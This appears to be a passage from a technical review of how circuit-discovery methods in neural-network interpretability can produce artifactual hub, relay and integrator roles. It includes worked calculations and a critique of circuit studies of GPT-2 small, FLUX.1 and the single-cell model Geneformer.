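The researchers also tested for joint dependence in versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on such questions, where the answer was "true" only if two connections were both present. They gave H2 the same push with the other connection present or absent. When it was present, H3's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. H3's response to H2 therefore depends on another input, which satisfies the causal definition of an integrator. The dependence is only partial, since these ratios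 correspond to a typical response about a fifth larger.

### What claim each definition supports

A role assigned by counting edges, such as hub, describes the graph in which the edges were counted. Anatomists mapped the worm's wiring without reference to any particular behavior, so a role based on that map is a claim about the animal's wiring. A transformer circuit contains only the edges that a selection rule kept. "H is a hub" therefore means that H has many edges in that subgraph, and the claim can become false if the rule drops one weak edge.

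Interventions can support a claim about the full model if the rest of the model is running during them. Mohapatra and Bassett's influence measurements meet this condition. The sequence of AUC values in the jet tagger doesn't, because each step sets all heads outside the growing set to zero. It shows what L1H3 adds to a network of four other heads, and the result could be different with eleven more heads active. Even in the full model, an effect is established only for the prompts and ablation used to measure it.

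A descriptive label applies to a head only on the inputs examined. A claim about the model's algorithm also needs causal evidence that later components use what the head writes. For either kind of role, results from a single task support a claim only about that task. For example, H3 would have looked like a dedicated Fact 1 relay if only Fact 1 had been tested.

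## How a selection rule can create stages by itself

Some selection rules keep edges in much the same arrangement whatever the model computes. Roles assigned by counting those edges then reflect the rule, even if every score is accurate.

### What makes a pattern an artifact

Suppose a researcher claims that a model has a property *F*, such as a few early components sending information to most of the others. The evidence is a pattern *T* in the circuit, such as a few early nodes with many outgoing edges. *T* is a selection artifact with respect to *F* if the same discovery method would also produce a circuit with *T* from a model that lacks *F* but has the same computational graph and yields a circuit of the same size.

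In practice this is a matter of degree, and the quantity that matters is the ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(T \mid F)}{\Pr(T \mid \text{not } F)}.$$

If the method returns *T* from 95% of models with *F* and from 90% of models without it, the likelihood ratio is 1.06. A researcher who gave *F* a 50% probability should raise it to about 51% after seeing *T*. An artifact is weak evidence for *F*, but it does not show that *F* is false. The same pattern can also be good evidence for another claim that the rule does not settle in advance.

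A selection artifact recurs in every run, so averaging over runs makes it look more convincing. Using more prompts or random seeds only reduces noise, which varies between runs. A circuit with a selection artifact can still be faithful. The six-node circuit in which H was no longer a hub had a faithfulness of 98%.

### Position in the layer order

The simplest artifact needs only a network with layers. Take *L* layers of *n* nodes, with a possible edge from each node to every node in every later layer. Let a rule keep each edge with probability *p*, at random and independently of the others. A node in layer *l* has *n*(*L* − *l*) nodes after it and *n*(*l* − 1) nodes before it, so its expected degrees are

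$$E[k^{\text{out}}] = pn(L-l), \qquad E[k^{\text{in}}] = pn(l-1).$$

A node's expected numbers of incoming and outgoing edges add up to *pn*(*L* − 1) in every layer, and only the split between them changes with depth. The expected number of two-edge paths through the node is the product of these two numbers, which is zero in the first and last layers and largest in the middle.

With 12 layers of 12 nodes and *p* = 0.05, the rule keeps about 475 of 9,504 edges. The figures below are calculated from these formulas, not measured on a model or taken from a published study.

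| Layer | Expected outgoing edges | Expected incoming edges | Expected two-edge paths through the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| 12 | 0 | 6.6 | 0 |

This circuit appears to have early hubs that broadcast, relays in the middle and late integrators that collect the results, even though the selection rule did not use the model at all. The pattern is stronger among the most connected nodes. A node in layer 1 has a 13% chance of having ten or more outgoing edges, compared with 0.3% for a node in layer 6. If "hubs" were defined as nodes with at least ten outgoing edges, most of them would therefore be in the first few layers.

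The same calculation works for GPT-2 small, using the graph with 32,491 edges. A first-layer head has 409 possible outgoing edges and 3 incoming ones, because its query, key and value can each take input only from the token embedding. A last-layer head has 2 possible outgoing edges, to the MLP block of its own layer and to the logits, and 432 incoming ones. If a rule kept 500 edges at random, then on average a first-layer head would have 6.3 outgoing edges and almost no incoming ones, a sixth-layer head would have 3.4 outgoing and 3.0 incoming, and a last-layer head would have almost no outgoing edges and 6.6 incoming ones. These figures nearly match the ones in the table.

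The gradient depends on edges that skip layers. If edges run only from one layer to the next, as in the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, each node outside the first and last layers has *n* possible incoming edges and *n* possible outgoing edges, so its expected in-degree and out-degree are both *pn*. The same model can therefore show a gradient from hubs to integrators in a graph with layer-skipping edges and no gradient in a graph without them.

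Dividing each node's degree by its number of possible edges removes the effect of position. In the random circuit, this gives 0.05 in every layer. Because a hub is defined relative to comparable nodes, it should stand out from other nodes in its own layer. At least one published hub claim, about a model of single-cell biology, may reflect position instead.

Real methods keep edges by score rather than at random, so the random circuit is only a baseline. If the nodes with the most outgoing edges in a circuit were in late layers, their position could not explain why they have so many. Scoring could also strengthen the tendency of earlier nodes to have more outgoing edges, for reasons that do reflect the model.

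Some claims about depth concern nodes instead of edges, and they need a different baseline. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates which subgraph of a given size best approximates a model's full output. In several language models, a small subgraph made up mostly of early-layer nodes reproduces the head of the output distribution (the most probable tokens). The paper concludes that the computation has two distinct phases. Nothing indicates that this result is an artifact of the selection procedure, and the calculation above doesn't directly apply to it. Ruling out an artifact would require knowing which layers the same procedure selects when a node's importance doesn't depend on its depth.

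### Filters that keep only connected nodes

Many methods delete every node that has no path to the output. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, which studies why language models choose a wrong token over a right one. They trace the difference between the two tokens' logits back through the layers, giving each hidden state (the residual stream at one layer and one token position) a share called its relevance. They discard states with an absolute relevance below 0.01. For each pair of layers, they keep the strongest edges that together carry 85% of the absolute relevance. Finally, they keep only states with a path to the last layer at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. They note that every remaining node lies on such a path "by construction".

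After this step, every node other than the target has at least one outgoing edge. The clean-up that Hanna and colleagues use also requires an incoming edge. In a sparser version of the random circuit, with *p* = 0.01 and about 95 edges, only 23% of the nodes in layer 6 have both incoming and outgoing edges before the clean-up. Here the clean-up treats the first layer as the input and the last as the output, and repeatedly deletes any other node that lacks an incoming or an outgoing edge. Afterwards, all the remaining nodes between those two layers have both. The resulting diagram shows information entering early, passing through intermediate nodes and arriving at the output, but the filter would produce this picture from any graph in which some path survives.

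A connectivity filter also magnifies earlier mistakes. If pruning wrongly removes one edge, the filter can remove everything upstream of it, as it did with R, P and Q in the six-node example. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (2026) warns that ad hoc pruning can sever paths in this way and can let in "ghost" components, which fail when researchers intervene on them. It proposes instead a single threshold for the whole network, combined with a statistical test.

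Tan and colleagues apply the 85% quota to each pair of layers separately so that differences in scale between layers do not distort the graph. This is a reasonable aim, but the quota also ensures that some edges survive pruning at every depth, even where the total relevance is tiny. A single global threshold could leave some layers empty, which would be informative.

Tan and colleagues also infer stages from 23 failures that the input tokens alone did not explain. They divide the relevance at the prediction position into three sources: the first token of the sequence, all other tokens, and a remainder called self bias. They then average each source over the early, middle and late layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model. With the first token excluded, self bias makes up about 0.73 of the total in the early layers and 0.49 to 0.51 in the middle and late layers. They describe this as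 an early phase that establishes a bias, a middle phase that integrates context and a late phase that amplifies the bias.

Self bias falls substantially after the early layers, but the peak of context integration in the middle layers is much less certain. The share of other tokens is about 0.51 in the middle layers, and if the two shares sum to 1, as their definitions suggest, it is at most about 0.02 lower in the late layers. Dividing the layers into three segments also fixed the number of phases in advance.

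Self bias may depend on pruning. It is the relevance that a node's incoming edges don't account for, so if the calculation uses the pruned graph, self bias includes the relevance of every deleted edge. That could explain part of the high self bias in early layers, and repeating the calculation on the unpruned graph would show how much. Tan and colleagues stress that the pattern holds in all 23 cases, which makes noise an unlikely explanation, but an artifact would be just as consistent across cases.

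### Methods that return chains

In some methods the stages are part of the output format. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for the parts of GPT-2 small responsible for general skills such as induction, which means continuing a sequence "A B … A" with "B". They argue that an ordinary circuit mixes the target skill with whatever else the prompts require. They therefore run ACDC on batches of ten samples and count how often each directed path occurs in the resulting circuits. A path counts towards the skill in a given sample if it appears in the circuit for the original text and in neither of two circuits for altered texts. One altered text keeps the background and removes the skill, and the other isolates what the model predicts from the last token alone. A path becomes a skill path if it counts in more than a fraction δ of all samples.

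Each skill path is a linear chain of components. Every node between the ends of a chain has one edge in and one edge out, so it is a topological relay within that chain, whatever it does in the model. If S sends to P and Q, and both send to Y, the method can only return the chains S→P→Y and S→Q→Y. It cannot record whether Y needs both inputs and is therefore an integrator.

The study offers skill paths as evidence for two conjectures. Stratification holds that simple skills are in shallow layers and complex skills in deeper ones, and inclusiveness holds that the paths of complex skills build on those of simpler skills. The path format itself could contribute to both findings. Edges in this graph always run to a later layer, so a chain of five components occupies five different layers. If the layers are drawn at random from the 12 available, a two-node chain ends in layer 8.7 on average and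 a five-node chain in layer 10.8, but the average layer of all components is 6.5 in both cases. If complex skills have longer chains, comparing where chains end would therefore suggest stratification even in a model that has none, while comparing average depth would not.

Similarly, the format makes some inclusiveness likely but not certain. Any circuit that contains A→B→C also contains A→B, so in a simple count of occurrences, the short path is at least as common as the long one. Excluding paths that occur in the altered texts removes this guarantee, because A→B may occur in them when A→B→C does not.

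There is experimental evidence that the chains matter. When the researchers removed a skill's paths (between 325 and 622, depending on the skill), the circuit failed to produce the original token for almost all of the 500 samples. Removing 500 random paths had a much smaller effect. But the random paths were not matched to the skill paths for frequency, and common paths may contain more of the strong edges. The test also cannot show that the model works in chains, because removing the edges of a branching structure would damage the output too. The researchers acknowledge that skill paths cannot reproduce the model's output on their own, so the usual faithfulness test is not available.

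### Pruning by influence

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs, and pruning one requires some measure of which nodes matter. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds such graphs for FLUX.1, an image generator. It ranks nodes by influence, the summed strength of all paths from a node to the target, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked nodes that accounts for 80% of the total influence.

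A matrix gives this sum directly. Let $A_{ij}$ be the absolute weight of the edge from node *i* to node *j*, divided by the total absolute weight of all edges into *j*. Each column of *A* then sums to 1, or to 0 if the node has no inputs. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the entries of $A^k$ add up the strengths of all paths with *k* edges. Adding paths of every length gives

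$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The series stops after finitely many terms because edges run only forward. The target's column of *B* lists every node's influence on the target.

Take four nodes, S, P, Q and Y, where Y is the target. S is the only input to P and the only input to Q. P supplies 65% of the input to Y and Q supplies 35%. With rows as senders and columns as receivers, in the order S, P, Q, Y,

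$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.65 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.35 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.65 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.35 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The influence of S is 1 × 0.65 + 1 × 0.35 = 1, that of P is 0.65 and that of Q is 0.35. The total is 2.00, so the kept nodes must add up to at least 1.60 to reach 80%. S and P together have 1.65, so the rule deletes Q. This leaves the chain S→P→Y, in which P looks like a relay that all information must pass through. The model has two parallel routes, and the deleted one carried 35% of the input to Y.

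Influence is highest for nodes upstream of where paths divide and later rejoin, because their influence is summed over every route. It is also high for a node that is the only input to an influential node, since all of the second node's influence is passed back to the first. All nodes in an unbranched chain therefore have equal influence, and if one ranks highly, the rule tends to keep the whole chain.

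Absolute weights also hide cancellation. Suppose P and Q copy S, and Y = 0.65P − 0.35Q. The matrices are the same as before, so S still has an influence of 1. But changing S from 1 to 0 now changes Y by only 0.30, less than changing P alone (0.65) or Q alone (0.35). S therefore has the most influence but the smallest total effect. After the rule deletes Q, the diagram shows S changing Y by 0.65, more than twice the true effect.

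Real attribution graphs also contain error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that the learned features don't capture. They absorb some influence at each step, so early nodes collect less. If errors supply 20% of the input to P, Q and Y, S's influence falls to 0.64, P's to 0.52 and Q's to 0.28. S still ranks first. Mazur and colleagues rank features separately from errors, so an 80% rule like theirs still deletes Q.

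Most of the visible structure in Mazur and colleagues' graphs also appears during pruning. Before pruning, a typical graph has 900 to 1,000 nodes and between 270,000 and 410,000 edges, more than half the number possible when the nodes are ordered and edges only run forward. Pruning removes over half of the nodes and about nine-tenths of the edges. The 80% rule applies separately to the part of the model that processes text and the part that processes the image, so nodes from both tend to survive. An earlier step merges all positions at which a feature is active into one node. This makes graphs easier to read, but the merged node has the connections of all its positions, so a feature active across the whole image can look like a hub for that reason alone.

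The ranking isn't arbitrary, because influence pruning can find nodes that matter even when it misrepresents how they are arranged. Mazur and colleagues tested some of the features that their graphs identified by changing them during image generation. In one experiment, they tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual color. With the same number of interventions, changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time.

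### Redundant and joint inputs

Pruning for the smallest faithful circuit can itself change the roles that components appear to have. Suppose A1 and A2 both copy S and feed an OR gate, B. ACDC first corrupts the edge from A1 to B. B stays at 1 because A2 is still 1, so ACDC removes the edge permanently. It then corrupts the edge from A2 to B. B now falls to 0 because the edge from A1 is gone, so ACDC keeps this edge and returns the chain S→A2→B.

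This circuit is perfectly faithful, and A2 is a bottleneck in it. Ablating A2 in the circuit destroys the output, but ablating it in the full model changes nothing. If ACDC had tried the edges in the other order, A1 would have looked like the bottleneck.

Chen and colleagues work through this case in their logic-gate study and check it on a toy transformer with one layer and two heads. For the OR gate, the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), where *x* is the sum of what the heads write. When both heads write 1, *x* is 2 and the output is flat, so EAP gives neither edge a score. For the AND gate, the output is max(0, *x* − 1), which has a slope of 1 at *x* = 2, so EAP finds both edges. Under denoising, *x* starts at 0, where the OR gate has a slope and the AND gate is flat. The table shows how many of a gate's two inputs each kind of method finds.

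| Intervention | Kind of method | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Greedy search (ACDC) or trained mask | Both | One | Both |
| Noising | Gradient estimate (EAP) | Both | None | Both |
| Denoising | Greedy search or trained mask | One | Both | Both |
| Denoising | Gradient estimate | None | Both | Both |

The same node B can therefore have two, one or no incoming edges. A researcher who identifies integrators by their incoming edges would call B an integrator after noising an AND gate and a relay after denoising it, even though the model has not changed.

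Measurements on GPT-2 small with the IOI task follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues took pairs of edges that their method had labeled as one type of gate, and measured the receiving node's effect on the output with both edges, one edge or neither in place. The unit is KL divergence:

| Gate | Both edges | Only one edge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
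| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

For the OR pairs, a single edge preserves 96% of the effect, so keeping the other has almost no benefit under a rule that rewards small circuits. These interchangeable inputs nearly always come from heads of the same class. An S-inhibition head, for example, receives OR inputs from several induction heads. A circuit that kept only one of them would show a single induction head where Wang and colleagues found a group. AND inputs usually come from different classes, as when an induction head needs both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head.

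OR gates can also produce noise and an artifact together. Only one of the interchangeable edges survives in each run, which is the artifact. Which one survives can vary between runs, because it depends on the search order in ACDC and on the starting values in a trained mask. To measure this variation, Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. They did this for noising alone and for noising and denoising combined, which should recover the complete gates. On IOI with 1,000 edges, noising alone produced more disagreements per pair than the combination did, by 89.6 for Edge Pruning, 21.8 for ACDC and only 4.7 for EAP. EAP is the most stable of the three, apparently because it misses OR edges altogether, so agreement between runs does not show that a circuit is complete.

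The mix of gates in a circuit also depends on the discovery method. In combined circuits of 5,000 edges for IOI, each of the three gate types (AND, OR and ADDER) accounts for between 30% and 41% of the edges that ACDC finds. With Edge Pruning, 57% are ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues explain that Edge Pruning optimizes each edge separately, and each edge in a two-input AND gate gets credit for only half of the gate's effect, so it is more likely to be removed. Since only AND and OR gates are integrators in the causal sense, the proportion of nodes that appear to integrate their inputs depends partly on the method. Chen and colleagues also note that their comparison cannot identify a further type, the XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

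### When the filter fits the question

Each of these procedures is reasonable in itself, but it is a mistake to attribute to the model a property that the filter imposed. Tan and colleagues want to know what made a model prefer a particular wrong token. A hidden state with no path to the prediction cannot have contributed, so deleting it loses nothing relevant unless pruning cut the path by accident. Similarly, someone who wants the smallest subgraph that still performs a task has good reason to keep only one of two interchangeable heads.

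| Procedure | Question it suits | Conclusion it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only nodes with a path to the output | Which nodes can reach the prediction? | The model's computation converges on this output, with few side branches |
| Returning chains | Which sequences of components recur? | The model works step by step, and no component combines several chains |
| Pruning by influence | Which nodes have the strongest routes to the target? | The remaining nodes are bottlenecks |
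| Keeping the smallest faithful circuit | What is enough to produce the behavior? | The components left out do nothing, or the ones kept are necessary |

The table covers conclusions drawn from a single circuit. Differences between circuits can be informative even when each circuit contains artifacts, as long as the same rule selected them all. Mazur and colleagues built graphs for successive steps of image generation and found that the computation depends mainly on the prompt at first and increasingly on the developing image later. Other researchers had already observed this shift with other methods. A fixed rule would not produce such a change by itself, but it could exaggerate one if, for instance, the number of active features also changed from step to step.

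## A worked case: hubs and an integration layer in a single-cell model

Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in single human cells. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that some features in its first layer are hubs, with edges to thousands of later features, and that a layer near the end integrates input from earlier layers. Choosing edges at random in a layered graph also produces early hubs and late integrators, and the paper gives enough counts to calculate how much of the pattern comes from position in the layers.

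### The model, its features and the edges between them

Geneformer's input is a ranked list of the genes active in one cell. Its developers, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, divide each gene's activity by its typical level across the training data and rank the genes by the result (*Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, 2026). A gene that is unusually active in this cell therefore ranks high even if its absolute level is low. During training, the model fills in hidden genes. The version Kendiukhov studied has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, and a residual stream of 1,152 dimensions.

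The nodes of the graph are features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained one for each layer. Each autoencoder turns the 1,152 numbers at a gene's position into 4,608 feature activations, keeps only the 32 largest, and adds up their directions to reconstruct the vector. The reconstructions capture 77% to 85% of the variance, depending on the layer. A feature counts as annotated if the 20 genes that activate it most overlap with a known biological gene set more than chance would predict. Depending on the layer, 45% to 59% of features are annotated.

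For the circuit study, Kendiukhov took the 30 best-annotated features from each of layers 0, 5, 11 and 15, or 120 in all. The inputs were 200 cells of K562, a laboratory line of leukemia cells. For each cell and each source feature, the procedure removes the feature's contribution from the residual stream, reruns the later layers, and records the change $\Delta_j$ in every later feature *j*. Across the cells, the effect size is

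$$d_j = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_j}{s_j},$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_j$ is the mean change and $s_j$ a standard deviation. Consistency is the share of cells in which the change has the same sign as the mean. The pair counts as an edge if |*d*| exceeds 0.5 and consistency exceeds 0.7.

The paper calls $s_j$ a pooled standard deviation, but the procedure stores only the mean and variance of the changes, so $s_j$ is probably the standard deviation of the changes themselves. If so, *d* measures how regular an effect is rather than how large. A change that averages 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.001 has *d* = 1 and becomes an edge, while one that averages 1 with a standard deviation of 3 has *d* = 0.33 and doesn't. The two conditions would also be nearly equivalent, since for normally distributed changes a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to a consistency of 0.69.

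The rest of the model is not held fixed during each ablation, so these edges are total effects, with any number of steps in between. A feature with a high out-degree is therefore a hub in the causal sense. In 80% of the edges *d* is negative, so removing the source lowers the target. Kendiukhov calls these edges inhibitory, although the source must have been raising the target.

### Broadcast hubs in the first layer

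The five features with the most targets are all in layer 0. The first, which Kendiukhov links to the organization of the Golgi apparatus (where cells sort proteins for transport), has 8,028 targets. The average number of targets also falls steadily as the source layer gets deeper, but a layer-0 feature can have targets in 17 later layers and a layer-15 feature in only two. The two "per later layer" columns in the table below are calculated from the published figures.

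| Source layer | Later layers | Average targets per feature | Average per later layer | Most targets of any feature | Most per later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2,459 | 145 | 8,028 | 472 |
| 5 | 12 | 1,389 | 116 | 4,703 | 392 |
| 11 | 6 | 1,033 | 172 | 3,536 | 589 |
| 15 | 2 | 615 | 307 | 3,257 | 1,629 |

Divided by the number of later layers, both measures are highest for layer 15 and third highest for layer 0. The best-connected feature in layer 15 affects about 36% of the features it could reach, while the Golgi feature affects about 10% of those it could reach.

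This correction is slightly biased against layer 0, because effects weaken with distance and layer 15 has only nearby targets. Kendiukhov also gives some counts for individual target layers, so source layers can be compared at equal distance. In the next layer, a source feature has on average 200 or slightly more targets if it is in layer 0, 191 if it is in layer 5, 223 in layer 11 and 279 in layer 15. The differences are smaller, but layer 0 still doesn't have the most targets. In layer 17, which features in all four source layers can affect, the averages are 58, 62, 145 and 336.

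The raw totals also count persistent information many times. The residual stream carries forward whatever layer 0 writes, and every later layer has its own autoencoder with its own features. A disturbance that stays in the stream can therefore add new targets in each of 17 layers even if no later component processes it.

Kendiukhov applied the same method to scGPT, another single-cell model, which has 12 layers. In scGPT, the middle source layer has the most edges per later layer (198, against 154 for layer 0 and 149 for layer 8). Kendiukhov contrasts this with Geneformer, "where L0 features are the most broadly connected", but the contrast depends on using a different measure for each model. Layer 0 ranks first in both models when measured by total targets per feature, and in neither when measured by targets per later layer.

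### The integration layer

The five features with the highest in-degree are all in layer 16. Between 88 and 93 of the 120 source features affect each of them, and Kendiukhov infers that layer 16 is a "convergent integration layer". But in-degree counts only the sources tested, and the number of those upstream grows with depth. It is 30 for features in layers 1 to 5, 60 in layers 6 to 11, 90 in layers 12 to 15 and 120 in layers 16 and 17, so only features in the last two layers can have an in-degree above 90. A feature in layer 4 that responded to every tested source upstream of it would have an in-degree of 30, too low to make the list.

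A fairer measure is the share of available sources that affect a typical feature. For layer 17, the four averages above sum to 601, which, with 30 sources in each group, gives about 18,000 edges into 4,580 features. The average feature there responds to 3.9 of 120 sources, or 3.3%. In layer 1 it responds to about 1.3 of 30, or just over 4%. The averages therefore show no sign that convergence grows towards the output. Kendiukhov doesn't give all four counts for layer 16, but layer-15 features have fewer targets there than in layer 17 (279 against 336). The five features with in-degrees around 90 do look exceptional, but they don't establish a general trend.

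Even a feature with 93 sources need not integrate them, because integration requires joint dependence. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, came closer to testing this by ablating features in groups of three and comparing the joint effect on layer 17 with the separate ones:

$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}.$$

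The ratio averaged 0.59 for features from the same biological pathway, compared with 0.74 for pairs. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no gates requiring several of them at once.

However, if *d* divides by the standard deviation of the changes, effects that simply add would give almost the same ratios. Suppose two ablations each cause a change with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the changes vary independently across cells. Added together, the changes have mean 2μ and standard deviation √2σ. The joint *d* is then √2 times each separate one, and the ratio is √2/2, or 0.71. For three features it is √3/3, or 0.58. Ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 are therefore weak evidence of redundancy, and they cannot rule out integration. Comparing the average changes without dividing by their spread would avoid the problem.

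### A cascade that could only run forward

The first study also describes stages in biological terms. Its method measures effects only on later layers, so every edge it can find runs from an earlier layer to a later one. Kendiukhov found 300 edges from features for the response to DNA damage to features for the cell cycle, and takes their direction as confirmation that the order of the layers matches the order of events in a cell, which detects damage first and then stops dividing. It would be more informative to compare the number and strength of these edges with those from cell-cycle features to DNA-damage features. The study reports 499 pairs of biological processes with edges in both directions, so an edge from one process to another is weak evidence of which comes first.

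One chain in this family runs from a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 to another in layer 5 (*d* = −3.84), then to a cell-cycle feature in layer 17 (*d* = −2.66). The layer-0 feature also affects the layer-17 feature (*d* = −2.30), which Kendiukhov describes as a skip connection that bypasses layer 5. But each edge measures a total effect, so this effect could pass entirely through the layer-5 feature. Showing a bypass would require ablating the layer-0 feature while holding the layer-5 feature at its clean value.

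### Tracing every feature in layer 5

The 120 source features were among the best annotated, which might have biased the results. In a follow-up study, Kendiukhov therefore traced all 4,065 layer 5 features active at 0.1% or more of positions and found 1,393,850 edges to features in layers 6, 11 and 17. The number of edges per feature has a heavy-tailed distribution, with a median of 284, a mean of 343 and a maximum of 2,138. There are 72 features with more than 1,000 edges.

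Kendiukhov suggests that these hubs are "major computational bottlenecks through which information must flow", but the published counts make this unlikely. They imply that only 6% to 7% of the edges start at the 72 largest hubs. These hubs are 1.8% of the features, so that is about four times their proportional share. High out-degree wouldn't establish a bottleneck in any case, because it doesn't rule out other routes.

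Eight of the top 20 hubs have no annotation. A random 20 would include about nine without one, because 46% of all the features traced are unannotated. Kendiukhov presents the eight hubs as evidence that selecting annotated features gives a distorted map, but also notes that annotation doesn't predict connectivity. Selecting by annotation does miss these hubs, and they may be worth studying, but they need not represent unknown biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, which examined Geneformer and two other models, found features for technical signals as well as biological ones.

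The follow-up also compares the average number of edges per feature, giving 1,737 for the selected features and 343 for all of them. The first figure is 52,116 divided by 30, but those 52,116 edges come from all 120 source features in four layers. The first study's own average for its 30 layer-5 features is 1,389, and that covers 12 target layers instead of three. Putting both studies on the same footing removes nearly all of the difference:

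| Layer-5 features | 30 selected | All 4,065 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 200 | 20 |
| Target layers | 12 | 3 |
| Edges per feature | 1,389 | 343 |
| Edges per feature and target layer | 116 | 114 |
| Edges per feature to layer 6 | 191 | 171 |
| Edges per feature to layer 17 | 62 | 63 |

The comparison is still approximate because the numbers of cells differ. Kendiukhov suggests that using only 20 cells reduced the power to detect small effects and so lowered the count. But the edge rule is a fixed cut-off on *d*, not a significance test, and with fewer cells the estimates of *d* scatter more widely in both directions. If a target's changes are normally distributed around zero, |*d*| exceeds 0.5 by chance in just under 4% of cases with 20 cells, and practically never with 200. The consistency condition removes some of these false edges, but each source has more than 13,000 possible targets,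 so a false-positive rate of 1% would add over 130 edges. The count for all features may therefore be too high, which would mean the selected features are somewhat better connected, but the data do not support the fivefold difference.

### Two totals for one graph

The first study's edge counts are inconsistent. The counts for its four source layers (73,769, 41,684, 30,981 and 18,438) sum to 164,872, more than three times the stated total of 52,116. Kendiukhov describes the total as the union of the significant edges from all source layers. No edge can start in two layers, so the union should contain all 164,872. The scGPT counts have a similar discrepancy, with layer counts that sum to 102,547 and a stated total of 31,380.

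A cap on the number of edges would explain this. If the program kept at most 50 edges for each source feature and target layer, Geneformer's graph could have at most 55,500 edges and scGPT's at most 31,500. The actual totals are just below these limits. Two smaller Geneformer experiments, with 8,298 and 5,098 edges, are also under the limit of 9,000 that would apply to each. The paper mentions no such cap, so this is a guess based on the arithmetic.

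If it is right, another selection rule was applied after the threshold, and statistics for the smaller graph, such as the 80% share of edges with negative *d*, may describe only the strongest edges. The five biggest hubs alone account for 30,833 edges, so the out-degrees must come from the larger set, but the in-degrees could come from either.

### Unequal features within a layer

Features in the same layer have the same possible targets, so position cannot explain why the top feature in layer 5 has 7.5 times as many edges as the median one, or why the 30 selected features in layer 0 range from 382 to 8,028 targets. Both studies measured these effects with the rest of the model running, which makes them reasonable evidence that some features affect far more of Geneformer than others in the same layer. They do not establish that layer 0 broadcasts or layer 16 integrates.

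Calling the well-connected features hubs also requires comparing them with equally active features, which neither study does. A feature that is active in more cells, or more strongly, has more chances to produce regular changes downstream, so some hubs may be well connected only because they are active often or strongly.

The list of hubs also depends on the autoencoder. When Kendiukhov switched to autoencoders trained on a mixture of K562 and other human cells, the leading hubs were features for histone modification, RNA processing and the response to DNA damage, instead of the Golgi feature. The model and the input cells were the same, although the new autoencoders covered only four layers. The input cells matter too. With the mixed-cell autoencoders, the average layer-0 feature had 236 targets in layer 5 on K562 cells, but only 75 on cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung. K562 is also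 an unusual input for this model, since Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues excluded malignant cells and immortalized cell lines from its training data.

A hub in the model is not necessarily a hub in a living cell. Kendiukhov compared the circuit's predictions with experiments that suppress individual genes in K562 cells. The circuit predicted the direction of change correctly for 56.4% of gene pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Both circuit studies are preprints by a single author. The unexplained totals are a good reason to recompute the edge counts from the released code before building on them.

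## What changes when the discovery method changes

Geneformer's leading hubs changed when Kendiukhov switched to a different set of autoencoders, although the model stayed the same. A researcher can check any role the same way, by repeating the discovery with another adequate method and seeing whether the role appears again.

A node's role is robust across methods if every adequate method selects the node and the same definition then gives it the same role. A role may not be robust because another adequate method leaves the node out, or because it keeps the node but connects it differently enough to change its role, for example from hub to relay.

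### What can vary, and what agreement is worth

Five parts of a discovery method can change separately:

| Part | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Scores | A trained mask instead of a gradient estimate |
| Selection rule | The top 200 edges instead of a greedy search, using the same scores |
| Ablation | Average activations instead of values from a corrupted prompt |
| Granularity | Separate nodes for a head's query and key instead of one node per head |
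| Data sample | New prompts of the same kind |

Many comparisons of discovery methods change several parts of the method at once. For instance, ACDC and EAP differ in both their scores and their selection rules, so a difference between their circuits could come from either.

Comparisons also tend to measure the overlap of nodes or edges, usually with the Jaccard index (the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union). This doesn't measure whether roles match. The chains S→A→Y and S→B→Y share no edges, so their Jaccard index is 0, but each contains a relay. They may or may not carry out the same mechanism. Conversely, suppose a circuit has 20 edges, three of which leave node H. If a second circuit is identical except that it lacks two of those three edges, the Jaccard index is 18/20, or 0.90, but H has changed from a hub to a possible relay.

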